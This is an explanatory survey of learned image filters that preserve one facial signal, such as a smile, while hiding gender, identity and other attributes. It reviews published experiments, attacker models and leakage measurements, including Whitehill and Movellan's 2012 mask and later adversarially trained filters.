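# Task-specific visual privacy: learned filters that keep one facial signal, such as a smile, and discard the rest

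## What a task-specific filter does and what counts as a leak

A task-specific privacy filter alters a picture of a face so that the recipient can still learn one chosen fact about the person, such as whether they are smiling, but not their identity, gender, race or age. The chosen fact is the task signal, and anything else someone could infer from the face is a sensitive attribute. The filter is called "learned" because engineers fit it to a large collection of example faces instead of writing its rules by hand.

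Older tools such as blur, pixelation and black bars (coarse redaction) hide the smile along with the identity. Face replacement, which swaps in a generated face, can hide the identity and still show gender and expression, as Meden, Rot and colleagues (2021) point out in *Privacy–Enhancing Face Biometrics*. Fawkes, one of the tools that Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) tested in *A False Sense of Privacy*, adds near-invisible changes to photographs so that face-recognition software trained on them makes mistakes. Unlike a learned filter, it leaves the face in plain view of any person who looks at the photograph.

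One concern behind these filters is what Meden and colleagues call function creep, in which a company collects faces for one purpose, with consent, and later uses them for another, such as profiling or advertising. The data minimisation principle in European data-protection law guards against this by requiring personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. A filter that passed only the smile would apply that principle literally.

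### How software reads a face

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel. A classifier is a program that uses those numbers to choose among a few categories, here "smiling" and "not smiling".

The program learns from examples how to match photographs to labels, without anyone writing the rule. People first label a large set of photographs, called the training data. A training procedure then runs the photographs through the program, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the program's internal settings to reduce the error. After many thousands of adjustments, engineers measure accuracy on photographs they held back from training. *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) used a smile classifier that was right on 91.8% of such photographs.

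Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its settings, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category. A list taken from a middle layer is called a feature vector. People can't interpret it, but other software can use it. For face recognition, developers train a network to produce vectors that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. Two photographs then count as a match if the distance between their vectors is short.

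### One face, from camera to recipient

Suppose someone uses a phone app that logs how often they smile in a day. The phone takes a picture, a filter on the phone alters it, and the phone sends the result to the app company. The company passes it to a smile classifier on rented cloud servers, and the classifier returns an answer. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) call the parties in such a chain the client, collector and server in *SoK*, an overview of data minimisation in machine learning. Here they are the sender, the app company and the cloud provider, and the last two are both recipients.

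If the filter runs on the sender's phone, the phone handles the whole face, so the sender has to trust the phone and whoever writes its software. Recipients get only what the filter lets through. If the filter runs on the app company's computers instead, the company receives the full photograph, and the sender has to trust it to filter the photograph and delete the original. Staab and colleagues observe that a defence placed early often protects against everyone further down the chain, while a late defence assumes that all the earlier parties are honest. The problem is worse when the person in the picture is not the one holding the camera, because someone filmed by a stranger's smart glasses has no say in whether a filter runs at all.

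An attacker could tap the connection, work at the app company, run the cloud service, or steal the archive of stored images years later. Ordinary encryption stops only the attacker who taps the connection, because the recipient decrypts the data to use it. Researchers who build learned filters therefore usually treat the recipient as the possible attacker. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that even an honest provider can leak data through a security flaw. The filter also doesn't protect the people whose photographs are used to train it, because its builders need labelled, unaltered images of them.

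The phone can send the server data in one of three forms. The first is an altered image that a person can look at, perhaps blotchy or ghostly, with a recognisable mouth. The second is a feature vector, which the phone produces by running the early layers of a network, leaving the server to run the rest. The third is a single bit that means "smiling" or "not smiling".

A feature vector can reveal private information even if nobody can see a face in it. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, trained a network on a public set of face photographs to detect smiling. An attacker given the network's feature vectors could infer the label "White" better than from the smile answer alone, although the network had not been trained on race.

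### Why anyone would send more than the answer

A phone can easily determine whether someone is smiling. Google's *Face detection* documentation describes a standalone software kit that detects expressions such as smiling on the device, fast enough for live video. If that is good enough, the phone could send one bit, smiling or not, instead of a learned filter's output, and data minimisation would seem to favour the bit. A filter therefore makes sense only if there is some reason to send more.

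One such reason is that people have to do the labelling, and they need an image they can view. A classifier for a new expression, or for faces that existing classifiers handle badly, can't be built until people have labelled thousands of pictures. Whitehill and Movellan (2011), in *Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters*, built a smile filter for this purpose, to be used on pictures that would go to untrusted online workers. The need remains. Nag (2026), in *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale*, reports in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen that workers at a Meta subcontractor in Kenya reviewed intimate clips from customers' AI glasses to help develop AI tools, and that Meta faces a lawsuit in the United States after the revelations. Bell (2026), in *How to stop Meta training its AI models*, describes a setting that affects whether workers can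 review photos and videos from a user's glasses. That setting is all or nothing, whereas a filter would let workers see what they need for labelling and little else.

Another reason is that the best classifier may be too large for the phone, or its owner may not want to hand it out. Cryptography makes it possible to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Mireshghallah and colleagues listed five such systems from 2017 to 2020 that ran between 318 and roughly 14,000 times slower than ordinary processing. These methods have improved since, but in 2025 Staab and colleagues still judged them impractical for many large-scale uses. A phone that cannot run the classifier may still be able to run a learned filter. Cloak, the filter that Mireshghallah and colleagues built, does all its heavy computation in advance. When it is used, it only adds some noise to the image and overwrites part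 of it with fixed values.

If the app stores only one bit and logs "not smiling" for someone who was grinning, nobody can later discover the error from that bit. A stored image or feature vector lets an engineer investigate a complaint, rerun an improved classifier on old data, or test whether errors fall more heavily on one group of people. But it is also what a thief would want, and it makes function creep possible. The longer the copy is kept, the more future attacks it has to withstand.

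### Measuring a leak against the chance rate

An attacker's accuracy in predicting a sensitive attribute means little unless it is compared with the chance rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. For example, an attacker might train a classifier that identifies gender from filtered pictures correctly 70% of the time. If 70% of the pictures show men, always answering "man" would do just as well, so the result shows no leak. If only half show men, the chance rate is 50%, and the attacker has learned a good deal from the filtered pictures.

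Stadler and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula:

leakage = log₂ (attacker's accuracy ÷ chance rate)

When the attacker's accuracy and the chance rate are both 70%, their ratio is 1 and the leakage is zero. If the attacker reaches 84% against the same chance rate, the ratio is 1.2 and the leakage is about 0.26.

For identity, the chance rate depends on how many people the attacker has to choose among. It is 0.1% with 1,000 equally common candidates and 33% with three. Hanisch and colleagues shrank the candidate group step by step and found that, for most of the face alterations they tested, recognition rose by more than the change in the chance rate could explain. This increases the risk to the sender, because a real attacker often has a short list of candidates. For example, someone who steals pictures from an office camera probably knows who works there.

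Measuring an attacker's accuracy can also miss a leak. Suppose 70 of 100 people have some attribute, and a filter produces two visibly different types of output, each for 50 people. Of the people with the first type, 45 have the attribute; of those with the second, 25 do. The attacker's best policy is to answer "yes" for the first type and either answer for the second, which gives 45 plus 25 correct answers, or 70%, the same as the chance rate. But the attacker now knows that a person with the first type of output has the attribute with 90% probability. Testing on a group in which half the people have the attribute avoids this problem, because any difference between the outputs for people with and without it then lets the best attacker beat chance.

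The answer itself also leaks some information about other traits. If 30 of 50 women smile and 20 of 50 men do, guessing "woman" for every smile and "man" for every straight face is right 60% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 50%. This is label-only leakage, and no filter that gives the correct answer can remove it. To measure what the filter leaks beyond the answer, Stadler and colleagues compare the accuracy of an attacker who has both the answer and the feature vector with that of an attacker who has only the answer, rather than with the chance rate.

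The definition assumes the best possible attacker, but an experiment tests only the attacker that the experimenters managed to train. A measured leak therefore shows that the filter's output still contains the information, while finding no leak may only mean that the attack was poor.

### Attackers of rising strength

The weakest attacker does not know about the filter and runs a classifier trained on ordinary photographs on the filtered ones. Hanisch and colleagues found that most published evaluations of face anonymisation tested only against this kind of attacker, which can be badly misleading. They give the example of a filter that cuts every face into square blocks and always shuffles them in the same order. Standard face recognition would probably fail on the shuffled images, so the filter would get an excellent privacy score. But every pixel is still there, and anyone who learns the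 order can reassemble the face.

A retrained attacker knows that a filter is in use and adapts by running it on faces whose attributes they already know, then training a new classifier on the filtered images. Running the filter is not hard if it ships in an app anyone can download. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know the method, and Hanisch and colleagues consider this assumption realistic here.

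Cloak illustrates how much more smile accuracy a filter can lose when it has to protect against retrained attackers. Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much random noise each number in the image could take before smile detection suffered, then replaced the numbers that could take the most noise with constants. With 95.6% of the image overwritten, attackers unaware of the filter fell to about 50% accuracy at detecting eyeglasses or black hair, while smile accuracy fell by 5.16%. To bring retrained attackers down to the same level, the researchers had to overwrite 98.3% of the image, which reduced smile accuracy to 78.9%.

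Fifty per cent is the chance rate only if half the test faces wear glasses. If few do, always answering "no glasses" would score much higher, and a score of 50% would suggest a badly tuned attacker more than a lack of information. Overwriting a number removes it permanently, but glasses can still show in the numbers that remain. At the same level of overwriting, the attacker looking for glasses kept more accuracy than the one looking for hair colour. The builders' explanation is that the parts of the face that matter for smiles overlap more with those that matter for glasses than with those that matter for hair colour.

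Retraining a recogniser on altered faces does not always help the attacker. It helped against all but two of the face alterations that Hanisch and colleagues tried, and the recogniser trained on ordinary photographs did best against one face-replacement method. No single recogniser did best against every alteration, so a serious test needs several.

The most ambitious attacker first tries to undo the filter. They run it on ordinary photographs to get pairs of original and filtered images, then train a reversal model to reconstruct the originals from the filtered versions. This cannot create information about the sender that the filtered picture lacks, and a good enough retrained classifier could in principle extract the same information directly. But a classifier has to be retrained for a chosen attribute, such as gender or age, whereas a restored face can be examined by any existing recogniser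 and by anyone who knows the sender. Hanisch and colleagues note that earlier reversal attacks worked well even on images in which a human observer could recognise nothing. The restored picture can also mislead the attacker, since a model trained on thousands of faces may fill the gaps with the features of a plausible stranger. Sharp, lifelike restorations therefore don't prove a leak until someone has checked that they match the right people more often than chance.

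## Tests with human viewers: the 2012 smile filter

Whitehill and Movellan presented their smile filter at a computer-vision conference in 2012, a year after they first posted it online. They knew of no earlier work that learned a filter to keep one attribute of an image while suppressing another. They tested the filter with online workers because those were the intended viewers of the filtered faces. The method handles attributes with two values, so they trained the filter to suppress gender and checked its effect on identity only afterwards.

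### Scoring how easily two groups can be told apart

The method needs one number for how separable smiling and non-smiling faces are, and another for men and women. Whitehill and Movellan took both from a ratio that the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936. Give every pixel a weight, multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight, and add up the results, so that each face gets a single score. The weights work well if the two groups have very different average scores and the scores within each group lie close together:

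J = (difference between the groups' average scores)² ÷ (variance of the scores within the groups)

The top of the fraction is the between-class variance and the bottom is the within-class variance. Each choice of weights gives a different J, and the largest possible one, J*, measures how separable the groups are. It has an exact formula. Let m be the list of pixel-by-pixel differences between the average smiling face and the average non-smiling face, and let W be the matrix of within-class variances and covariances of the pixels. The best weights are then W⁻¹m, and

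J* = mᵀW⁻¹m

With a formula, a computer can work out exactly how J* responds to a small change in the filter.

Whitehill and Movellan also regularised W by replacing it with 0.9W + 0.1I, where I is the identity matrix. This adds a fixed 0.1 to every pixel's variance. Statisticians normally do this to keep a classifier from relying on pixels that hardly vary. It has a much larger role in this filter, as the two-pixel example below shows.

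### The mask and the viewable picture

The filter itself is a mask of 256 numbers, one for each pixel of a 16 by 16 picture, and it multiplies each pixel by its number. Training looks for the mask that makes this quantity as small as possible:

R = log (J* for gender ÷ J* for smile) + a penalty on large mask values

R is low when gender is hard to separate and smile is easy. The procedure, gradient descent, starts from random mask values between 0 and 1, calculates which small change would lower R, makes that change and repeats. It may stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

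The training pictures came from GENKI, a collection of 60,000 faces that people had labelled for smile and gender. Whitehill and Movellan chose 1,740 faces that looked almost straight at the camera, half of them men and half of them smiling. They lined up the pictures by the eyes and mouth and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels.

A masked picture may not look like a face, which makes it useless to a human labeller. A second step therefore uses ridge regression to find the linear transformation that best turns masked pictures back into the originals, subject to a penalty on large coefficients. Restoring a very faint pixel requires a large coefficient, so the penalty leaves faint pixels faint. The researchers adjusted the penalty's strength by eye, using only training pictures, until the smile was clear but gender was not. They explained that the penalty was necessary because many of the masks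 are invertible, so plain regression would have recovered the original faces "with no loss of information".

### A mask that hides without deleting

The problem arises even in an image with two pixels. Suppose pixel 1 indicates whether the person is smiling and pixel 2 indicates gender. Each pixel has a within-class variance of 1, and its two class averages are 2 apart. The ratio of the squared difference between averages to the variance is then 2² ÷ 1 = 4 for both pixels.

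If the mask leaves pixel 1 unchanged and multiplies pixel 2 by 0.1, the gender averages are 0.2 apart, which squares to 0.04, and the within-class variance falls to 0.01. With the regularisation of 0.1, the variance in the formula becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, and the gender ratio drops to 0.04 ÷ 0.109, or about 0.37. By the training score, the mask has nearly eliminated gender, while the smile ratio is still 4.

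Without regularisation, gender's ratio is still 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4, because the gap between men and women and the variation that might obscure it have shrunk proportionally. An attacker can recover the original by multiplying pixel 2 by 10.

The same holds for all 256 pixels. A mask D changes m to Dm and W to DWD, and the D's cancel in the formula for J* as long as no mask value is zero. Without the added 0.1, every such mask would have the same ratio of gender to smile, and gradient descent would only reduce the penalty on large values. The training therefore rewards making gender faint, whether or not it can still be recovered.

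The example uses average variances, whereas Whitehill and Movellan's W sums the squared deviations over all the pictures. With 1,740 pictures, the fixed 0.1 has much less effect, and a mask would have to reduce pixel 2 to about 1/400 of its original contrast to lower the ratio by the same amount.

Ridge regression doesn't remove the gender information either. If the two classes are equally common and the penalty added to the average squared error is 0.06 times the squared coefficient, the viewable picture in the two-pixel example keeps 97% of the smile pixel's original contrast and 25% of the gender pixel's. A viewer sees a clear smile and a washed-out gender cue, but software can restore the cue by multiplying it by 4. A mask value of exactly zero does destroy information, as does rounding when someone saves the picture with a limited number of grey levels. Whitehill and Movellan did not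 measure how much gender information survived in the saved pictures.

### What the workers could tell

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each smile question, they saw two filtered faces, one smiling and one not, and chose the one that was "smiling more". In the gender questions, as Whitehill and Movellan describe them, they saw a man and a woman and chose the face that looked "more female". Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tasks. For each task, ten workers judged 50 pairs drawn from 100 faces not used in training, and the majority answer counted. The researchers repeated the tests with unfiltered faces, with a crop that showed only the mouth, and with a second filter trained to keep gender and suppress the smile.

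Whitehill and Movellan gave no margins of error. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, from Wilson's formula applied to 50 pairs.

| Pictures shown | Smile accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94% (84–98) | 98% (90–100) |
| Smile filter | 96% (87–99) | 58% (44–71) |
| Mouth-only crop | 96% (87–99) | 74% (60–84) |
| Reverse filter | 64% (50–76) | 86% (74–93) |

The fall in gender accuracy from 98% to 58% is far too large to be due to chance. With the smile filter, workers got 29 of 50 pairs right, where guessing would average 25. They may have been guessing, or their true accuracy may have been as high as about 70%. The rise in smile accuracy from 94% to 96% is a difference of one pair, which could easily be chance.

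The crop is the more interesting comparison, because showing only the mouth is what most people would try first. It leaked more gender information than the learned filter, 74% against 58%, and Whitehill and Movellan concluded that a learned filter can beat a hand-made one even when the designer knows where the signal is. They may well be right, but the evidence is weak. If the two sets of pairs were independent samples, the 95% interval for the 16-point gap runs from about −2 to 34 points, which includes zero. Combining the votes with a method that estimates each worker's reliability gave 72% and 54%, a similar gap, but this isn't independent evidence because it uses the same votes.

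The mask and the crop could rank in the opposite order if software, rather than people, tried to identify gender. The crop keeps 50 of the 256 pixels and deletes the rest. If the learned mask has no zeros, an attacker can undo it, recover the whole face and crop it to the mouth, so the masked picture contains at least as much information about gender as the crop does. The workers' scores measure how visible gender was, so an invertible mask can score better than a crop that deletes information.

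In the same work, Whitehill and Movellan found a similar result with artificial pictures, each containing one vertical and one horizontal line. They wanted to keep the vertical line and hide the horizontal one. In one test, they calculated which combinations of pixels best revealed the horizontal line's position and irreversibly removed them. People could still see the horizontal lines unless the vertical ones disappeared too. A learned filter made the horizontal lines nearly invisible. Whitehill and Movellan suggested that masks and similar filters may be harder for humans to "invert".

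### Matching a face to a name

To test whether the filter hid identity, the researchers showed workers one face and asked them to find it among ten unfiltered candidates. The filter had altered the face in half of the 40 questions. All ten workers answered every unfiltered question correctly. On the filtered questions, their combined vote was correct 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

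A score of three correct answers out of 20, compared with the expected two, has a 95% interval from about 5% to 36%. An accuracy of 36% would be a serious leak of identity. The best of the ten workers scored six out of 20, or 30%. If all ten had been guessing, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 11%, so the score is weak evidence that some identity information remained.

The task was easier than real identification in one respect, because workers matched a filtered picture to its original, with the same pose and lighting. But the workers had no reason to know the people in the pictures, and a colleague or relative might recognise more. Whitehill and Movellan had not expected a gender filter to hide identity so well. They guessed that gender is one of the main ways in which faces differ, so removing it also removes much of the identity.

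### The test that was missing

In the 2012 experiments, strangers looking at these small filtered pictures could barely tell men from women. Nobody trained a classifier to recover gender from the filtered faces, so the pictures may still have contained that information.

Whitehill and Movellan did train a classifier on filtered faces, but they used the reverse filter, which keeps gender and weakens the smile, and trained the classifier to identify gender. Smiling was correlated with gender in the training pictures, and the correlation was completely reversed in the test pictures, so a classifier that relied on smiles would fail. Accuracy on pairs was 92% with filtered pictures and 79% with unfiltered ones, so the filter evidently made the classifier rely less on smiles. But training a classifier to identify gender doesn't teach it to detect a faint smile, and the type they used compares pictures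 by the distances between them, which faint pixels barely affect.

In an outside test, Hamm (2016), in *Minimax Filter*, compared several learned filters on the same 1,740 training and 100 test faces, including a mask made with Whitehill and Movellan's own code. Hamm trained logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights and adds up pixels, on each filter's output. The classifier identified gender correctly 90% of the time on unfiltered faces. Its accuracy fell to almost 50%, the chance rate, with the best filter in the comparison, and was close to that with Whitehill and Movellan's mask.

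This is better evidence than the workers' votes, and it favours the filter, but it may still overstate the protection for the same reason that the training score does. Hamm's classifier had a small penalty on the square of each weight. If the mask shrinks a pixel to a 400th of its value, the classifier needs a weight 400 times as large to use it, which makes the penalty 160,000 times as large. The penalty may therefore have stopped the classifier from using information that the mask had left in the image, although a mask with many values at or near zero would have given the same result. An attacker can find out which explanation is right by first rescaling every pixel to the same spread, a routine preparation step that cancels any mask without zeros. Later researchers built much stronger retrained attackers.

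### Why people are no longer the hardest test

In 2012 a human viewer was a reasonable stand-in for a capable attacker. Ruchaud, Antipov and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of privacy protection filters on gender recognition*, compared how well people and a neural network could recognize gender in whole-body surveillance images. They showed 2,652 online workers 300 images under five kinds of coarse redaction, each at three strengths, and tested a network trained only on unaltered pictures on the same task. People and the network did almost equally well overall, though the network was about 10% better on pixelated images and people were about 15% better on darkened ones.

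The darkening applies the two-pixel example to a whole picture, multiplying every pixel by 0.1 at the strongest setting. Ruchaud and colleagues suspected that some workers had turned up the brightness of their screens. People may therefore have outperformed the network because they could reverse the darkening. Multiplying the pixel values back up before classification would have given the network the same advantage, and training it on altered pictures might have helped more.

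*A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that replaces a patient's face in a video with a computer-generated 3D model whose eyes and eyelids move as the patient's do. Eye specialists mostly reached the same diagnoses from the masked videos as from the originals, but people had trouble identifying the patients. When asked to match a masked face to one of five photographs or answer "other", they were right 27.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for cropped pictures. Guessing among the six options would give about 17%, so the masks kept a little of the patients' likeness. Three standard face-recognition programs found the right patient among 405 less than 2% of the time.

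The original test used programs to compare a masked face with ordinary photographs. Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye (2023), in *Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, tested an attacker who has the masking software and can mask the photographs too, then compare masks with masks. The original code was incomplete, so they used a similar 3D face model and 555 people from a public video collection. They identified 0.7% of people when comparing masks with photographs, close to the original result, and 52% when comparing masks with masks, without retraining the recogniser. They wrote that anonymity takes "much more than an individual not being recognized by the human eye".

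Yang, Lyu and colleagues objected in their 2023 reply to the critique that the test faces were not patients, that a hospital could keep its face model secret, and that both masks of each person came from the same video, which a real attacker would not have. The last objection is strong. Two frames from one video share lighting, camera and often expression, so the 52% would probably fall with separate recordings, though even a much lower figure would be far above the 0.2% expected from guessing among 555 people. The secrecy objection is weaker, because someone may leak or imitate the model.

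Software can amplify differences too faint for a human viewer to see, and it can compare one face with a whole database, a task that would tire a person. An attacker can also retrain the software on filtered faces, whereas Whitehill and Movellan don't describe any such practice for their workers.

Human judgements of face anonymisation sometimes match automatic measurements, but not for every method. In *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction*, a 2024 study of face replacement, about 30 participants compared replaced faces with other photographs of the same people, and the results were consistent with those of machine recognisers. *How Private is Private?* (2026) collected 1,386 judgements from 22 people and compared them with automatic scores. For a face-replacement method called CIAGAN, the human score for preservation of attributes was 0.159, while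 the automatic score on the same scale was 0.468. A privacy test that relied on those viewers would have missed much of what software could still detect.

Testing with human viewers is still the right way to judge whether a person can do the task. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (2019) had 40 volunteers watch 30 videos altered by a learned filter. They named the action correctly 58% of the time, compared with 96% for the unaltered videos and about 3% for guessing. That loss could rule out the filter for someone who needs labels, however well it hides faces. *How Private is Private?* similarly found that none of the methods it tested hid identity from people while leaving most other attributes visible to them, and that people rated the faces they could not identify as unnatural. The task was easier for Whitehill and Movellan's filter, since it had to preserve only the smile and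 the result did not have to look natural.

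## Experiments with filters trained against a simulated attacker

Whitehill and Movellan trained their mask against a fixed formula for the distance between two groups of faces. Later researchers replaced the formula with a classifier that learns to predict the sensitive attribute while the filter trains, an approach called adversarial training. This simulated attacker can find cues that a formula misses, and it adapts when the filter hides some of them.

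### One round of training

To train a filter that keeps the smile and hides gender, developers need face images labelled for both, and three programs: the filter, a smile classifier, and a simulated attacker that guesses gender.

Each training round starts with a batch of perhaps 128 photographs, which the filter alters. The training procedure first adjusts the smile classifier and the attacker to reduce their errors on the altered pictures. It then keeps both classifiers fixed and calculates how a small change to each of the filter's settings would affect them. It moves the settings in the direction that helps the smile classifier and hurts the attacker. The next round adjusts both classifiers to the slightly changed filter. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018) ran 860,000 such rounds in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*.

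A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its error is usually measured by the log loss. This is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to reach the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is 50%, 0.07 bits when it is 95%, and 4.3 bits when it is 5%.

Hamm's *Minimax Filter*, which appeared in its final form in 2017, combines the two losses in one objective. The best filter is the one that minimises

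−(lowest loss any attacker can reach) + ρ × (lowest loss any task classifier can reach)

The first term describes the strongest attacker for a given filter. The filter has to minimise the maximum that an attacker can achieve, hence the names "minimax" and "min-max".

The weight ρ sets how much privacy the filter must gain to justify a given loss of task accuracy. If a change to the filter raises the attacker's loss by 0.1 bits and the smile classifier's loss by 0.02 bits, then with ρ = 10, the value Hamm used, the smile loss counts as 0.2 and the total goes up by 0.1, so the change is not worth making. With ρ = 1, the total goes down by 0.08 and the change is worthwhile. With ρ = 0, the smile loss doesn't count at all, so a filter that turned every photograph into the same grey square would be a perfect solution.

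Small differences in the weight can have large effects, so testing only a few values can miss a useful one. In *Learning Representations for Utility and Privacy*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues trained a filter to let a face recogniser identify consenting users but not others. They used a weight α between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring privacy. At α = 0.30, the recogniser's five best guesses included the right person for 94.7% of consenting users and 86.1% of the others. At α = 0.35, the figures were 93.5% and 15.3%. At α = 0.50, the figure for consenting users fell to 70.7%.

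### Reversing the guesses

If a filter makes an attacker name the wrong gender 95% of the time, it has swapped the gender cues without hiding gender. These data sets have only two gender labels, so anyone who notices the pattern can reverse every guess and be right 95% of the time.

The log loss makes this problem worse because it rewards a filter more for misleading the attacker than for removing the information. If the filter removed every trace of gender, the attacker could do no better than assign each gender a 50% probability, for a loss of 1 bit. An attacker that assigns 95% probability to its answer and is wrong 95% of the time has an average loss of about 4.1 bits. A training procedure that only raises the attacker's loss will therefore push the filter toward misleading the attacker, even though the attacker could cut its loss to about 0.3 bits by reversing its guesses.

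In theory, the min-max objective rules this out, since the best attacker for any filter would already have reversed its predictions. Pittaluga and colleagues show that the loss of such a fully adapted attacker measures exactly how much information about the attribute remains. Hamm's procedure comes close to this ideal by training the attacker nearly to its optimum before each change to the filter. That is practical for a simple classifier, but a large neural network may need a million steps to reach its optimum, and builders usually give it only a few between filter updates. The attacker is then always slightly out of date, and the filter can keep the attacker's accuracy low by moving cues around.

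One remedy is to change the filter's goal to making the attacker uncertain. Pittaluga and colleagues train the filter to raise the probability of whichever answer the attacker currently rates less likely. If the attacker gives "woman" a 95% probability, the filter pushes it towards "man". Once "man" becomes the more likely answer, the push reverses, so the attacker's prediction tends to settle near even odds. *InfoScrub* (2020) pursues the same goal in two stages. The first learns to invert an attribute in the picture, which alone would be a visible version of the reversed-guess failure. The second searches between the original and inverted pictures for a version that leaves the attribute as uncertain as possible.

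Even odds are the right target only if the two values are equally common. If 60% of the faces belong to women, an attacker with no information should assign "woman" a probability of 60%. *Learning to Collaborate for User-Controlled Privacy* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) therefore trains its filter to make the attacker's probabilities match the proportions in the data.

An uncertain attacker may still be a poor one. The other remedy is to test the filter by freezing it and training a new attacker on its output until accuracy stops rising. Pittaluga and colleagues did this with photographs of places, where their filter had to hide whether a picture showed an army base and keep whether it showed an airport terminal. Chance accuracy was 50%. With ordinary adversarial training, the simulated attacker ended at 51%, but a fresh attacker reached 84.3%. With even-odds training, the simulated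 attacker ended at 52% and the fresh one at 65.3%. When the researchers swapped the two categories, the fresh attacker reached 84.5% after ordinary training and 73.5% after even-odds training. Even-odds training reduced the leak in both cases, but a substantial leak remained.

On the original photographs, classifiers passed 90% accuracy within 20,000 training steps. Fresh attackers trained against the even-odds filters took between 1 and 4.5 million steps to stop improving, so a tester with less computing power could have reported a much smaller leak.

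Pittaluga and colleagues also compared their filter with a blur that produced pictures of the same size, 28 by 28 pixels, and trained new classifiers on the output of each.

| Pictures | Army base (hidden) | Airport terminal (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Blurred | 91.4% | 86.9% |
| Learned filter | 65.3% | 91.6% |

The learned filter beat the blur on both measures, but its advantage shrank when it had more to preserve. Requiring it to keep alleys as well raised the attacker's accuracy on army bases to 71.7%, and adding airfields raised it to 80.7%. This favours filters with one narrow task, such as detecting a smile. But these filters produce coloured patterns that need not resemble a photograph, so a human labeller could not use them. Scenes may also be easier or harder to censor than faces.

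### Keeping the expression

Hamm built two versions of the minimax filter to compare with Whitehill and Movellan's mask, one linear and the other a small neural network. The linear filter replaced the 256 pixels with between 10 and 100 weighted sums. Unlike a mask without zeros, it cannot be undone, because 100 sums are too few to determine 256 unknown numbers. The linear filter hid gender best, and the network kept expression best. Before filtering, classifiers read expression with 90% accuracy, and Hamm reports little loss from filtering.

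Discarding some numbers does not guarantee that the rest reveal nothing about gender, and Hamm's attacker was a weak test of whether they did. It was logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that the filter had trained against, and it can use a number only if higher values point to one gender and lower values to the other. If the filter's output were 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women, logistic regression would find no useful weight for that number and would do no better than chance. A classifier that squared the number first would be right every time. The test set was also small, and a score of 50 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 40% and 60%.

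*Adversarial Mask Generation for Preserving Visual Privacy* (Gupta, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter from Amazon that needs no labels for gender or identity. A neural network scores each pixel's importance to the task. The filter keeps the top K% of pixels, where the builder chooses K, and blacks out the rest. One classifier identifies the emotion from the remaining pixels, while a simulated attacker tries to identify the same emotion from the discarded ones. The filter is trained so that the attacker can only guess.

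The attacker is therefore trained to find leftover task signal, and no part of the training checks for private information. Training moves the emotion cues into the visible part of the picture, and only the limit K keeps other information out, so a pixel that reveals both the expression and the person's identity stays visible.

Gupta and colleagues tested the filter on pictures of neutral, happy and surprised faces. It lowered emotion accuracy from 92.5% to 88.6%. To measure privacy, they fed the original and masked pictures to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, and measured the similarity of the two feature vectors. Identical pictures score 1, and the masked faces scored 0.20 on average. The same design trained without the simulated attacker scored 0.48 with 89.8% emotion accuracy, so training against the attacker hid much more of the face and lowered accuracy by about one more percentage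 point. For a version that kept hair colour, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.6%, and similarity was 0.35.

Those similarity scores are hard to translate into a risk of identification because they don't show how often a recogniser would pick the right person from a list. They also come from a network trained on ordinary faces, and one trained on masked faces might do much better. Blacking out pixels removes them entirely, which is an advantage over shading, but the filter draws a new mask for every photograph, so the outline of the visible area could itself carry information about the face.

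### Hiding the smile

Other experiments treat the smile as the sensitive attribute to remove, so they provide more evidence about the training method than about filters that keep smiles.

Bertran and colleagues trained a filter to keep gender and hide smiling on CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 faces with labels for 40 attributes. After filtering, gender accuracy went from 94.2% to 91.2% for men and from 94.5% to 96.1% for women. Smile accuracy fell from 93.3% to 54.0% for men and from 92.0% to 60.0% for women. These results are close to ideal, but they come from the classifiers used to train the filter. Pittaluga's group saw scores of this kind rise from 51% to 84% when they trained a new attacker.

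Bertran and colleagues had already found in 2018 that a filter's protection depends heavily on the choice of attacker. Their filter kept identity and hid gender. They tuned one version to defeat a single fixed gender classifier, then tested it against other classifiers that were equally good on ordinary photographs. By their measure, the protection worsened by up to 90%. A version trained against an attacker that could adapt held up against the other classifiers, although only the attacker's last layer could change during training.

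The later design, from *Adversarially Learned Representations for Information Obfuscation and Inference* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2019), replaces the fixed weight α with a leakage budget. The builder chooses a number of bits, and the training penalises the filter only when the attacker appears to extract more than that. A budget in bits is easier to interpret than α, but the training can enforce it only against the simulated attacker it uses. In their conference slides, Bertran and colleagues list "Reliance on adversary as a proxy for information" among the method's limitations.

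Other researchers reproduced this method, whose code was public, and compared it with their own filter in *Obfuscation via Information Density Estimation* (2019). On CelebA faces altered by either filter, the accuracy of their emotion classifier fell towards chance, while their gender classifier still worked well. So the filter from Bertran's group can confuse classifiers that were not used to train it.

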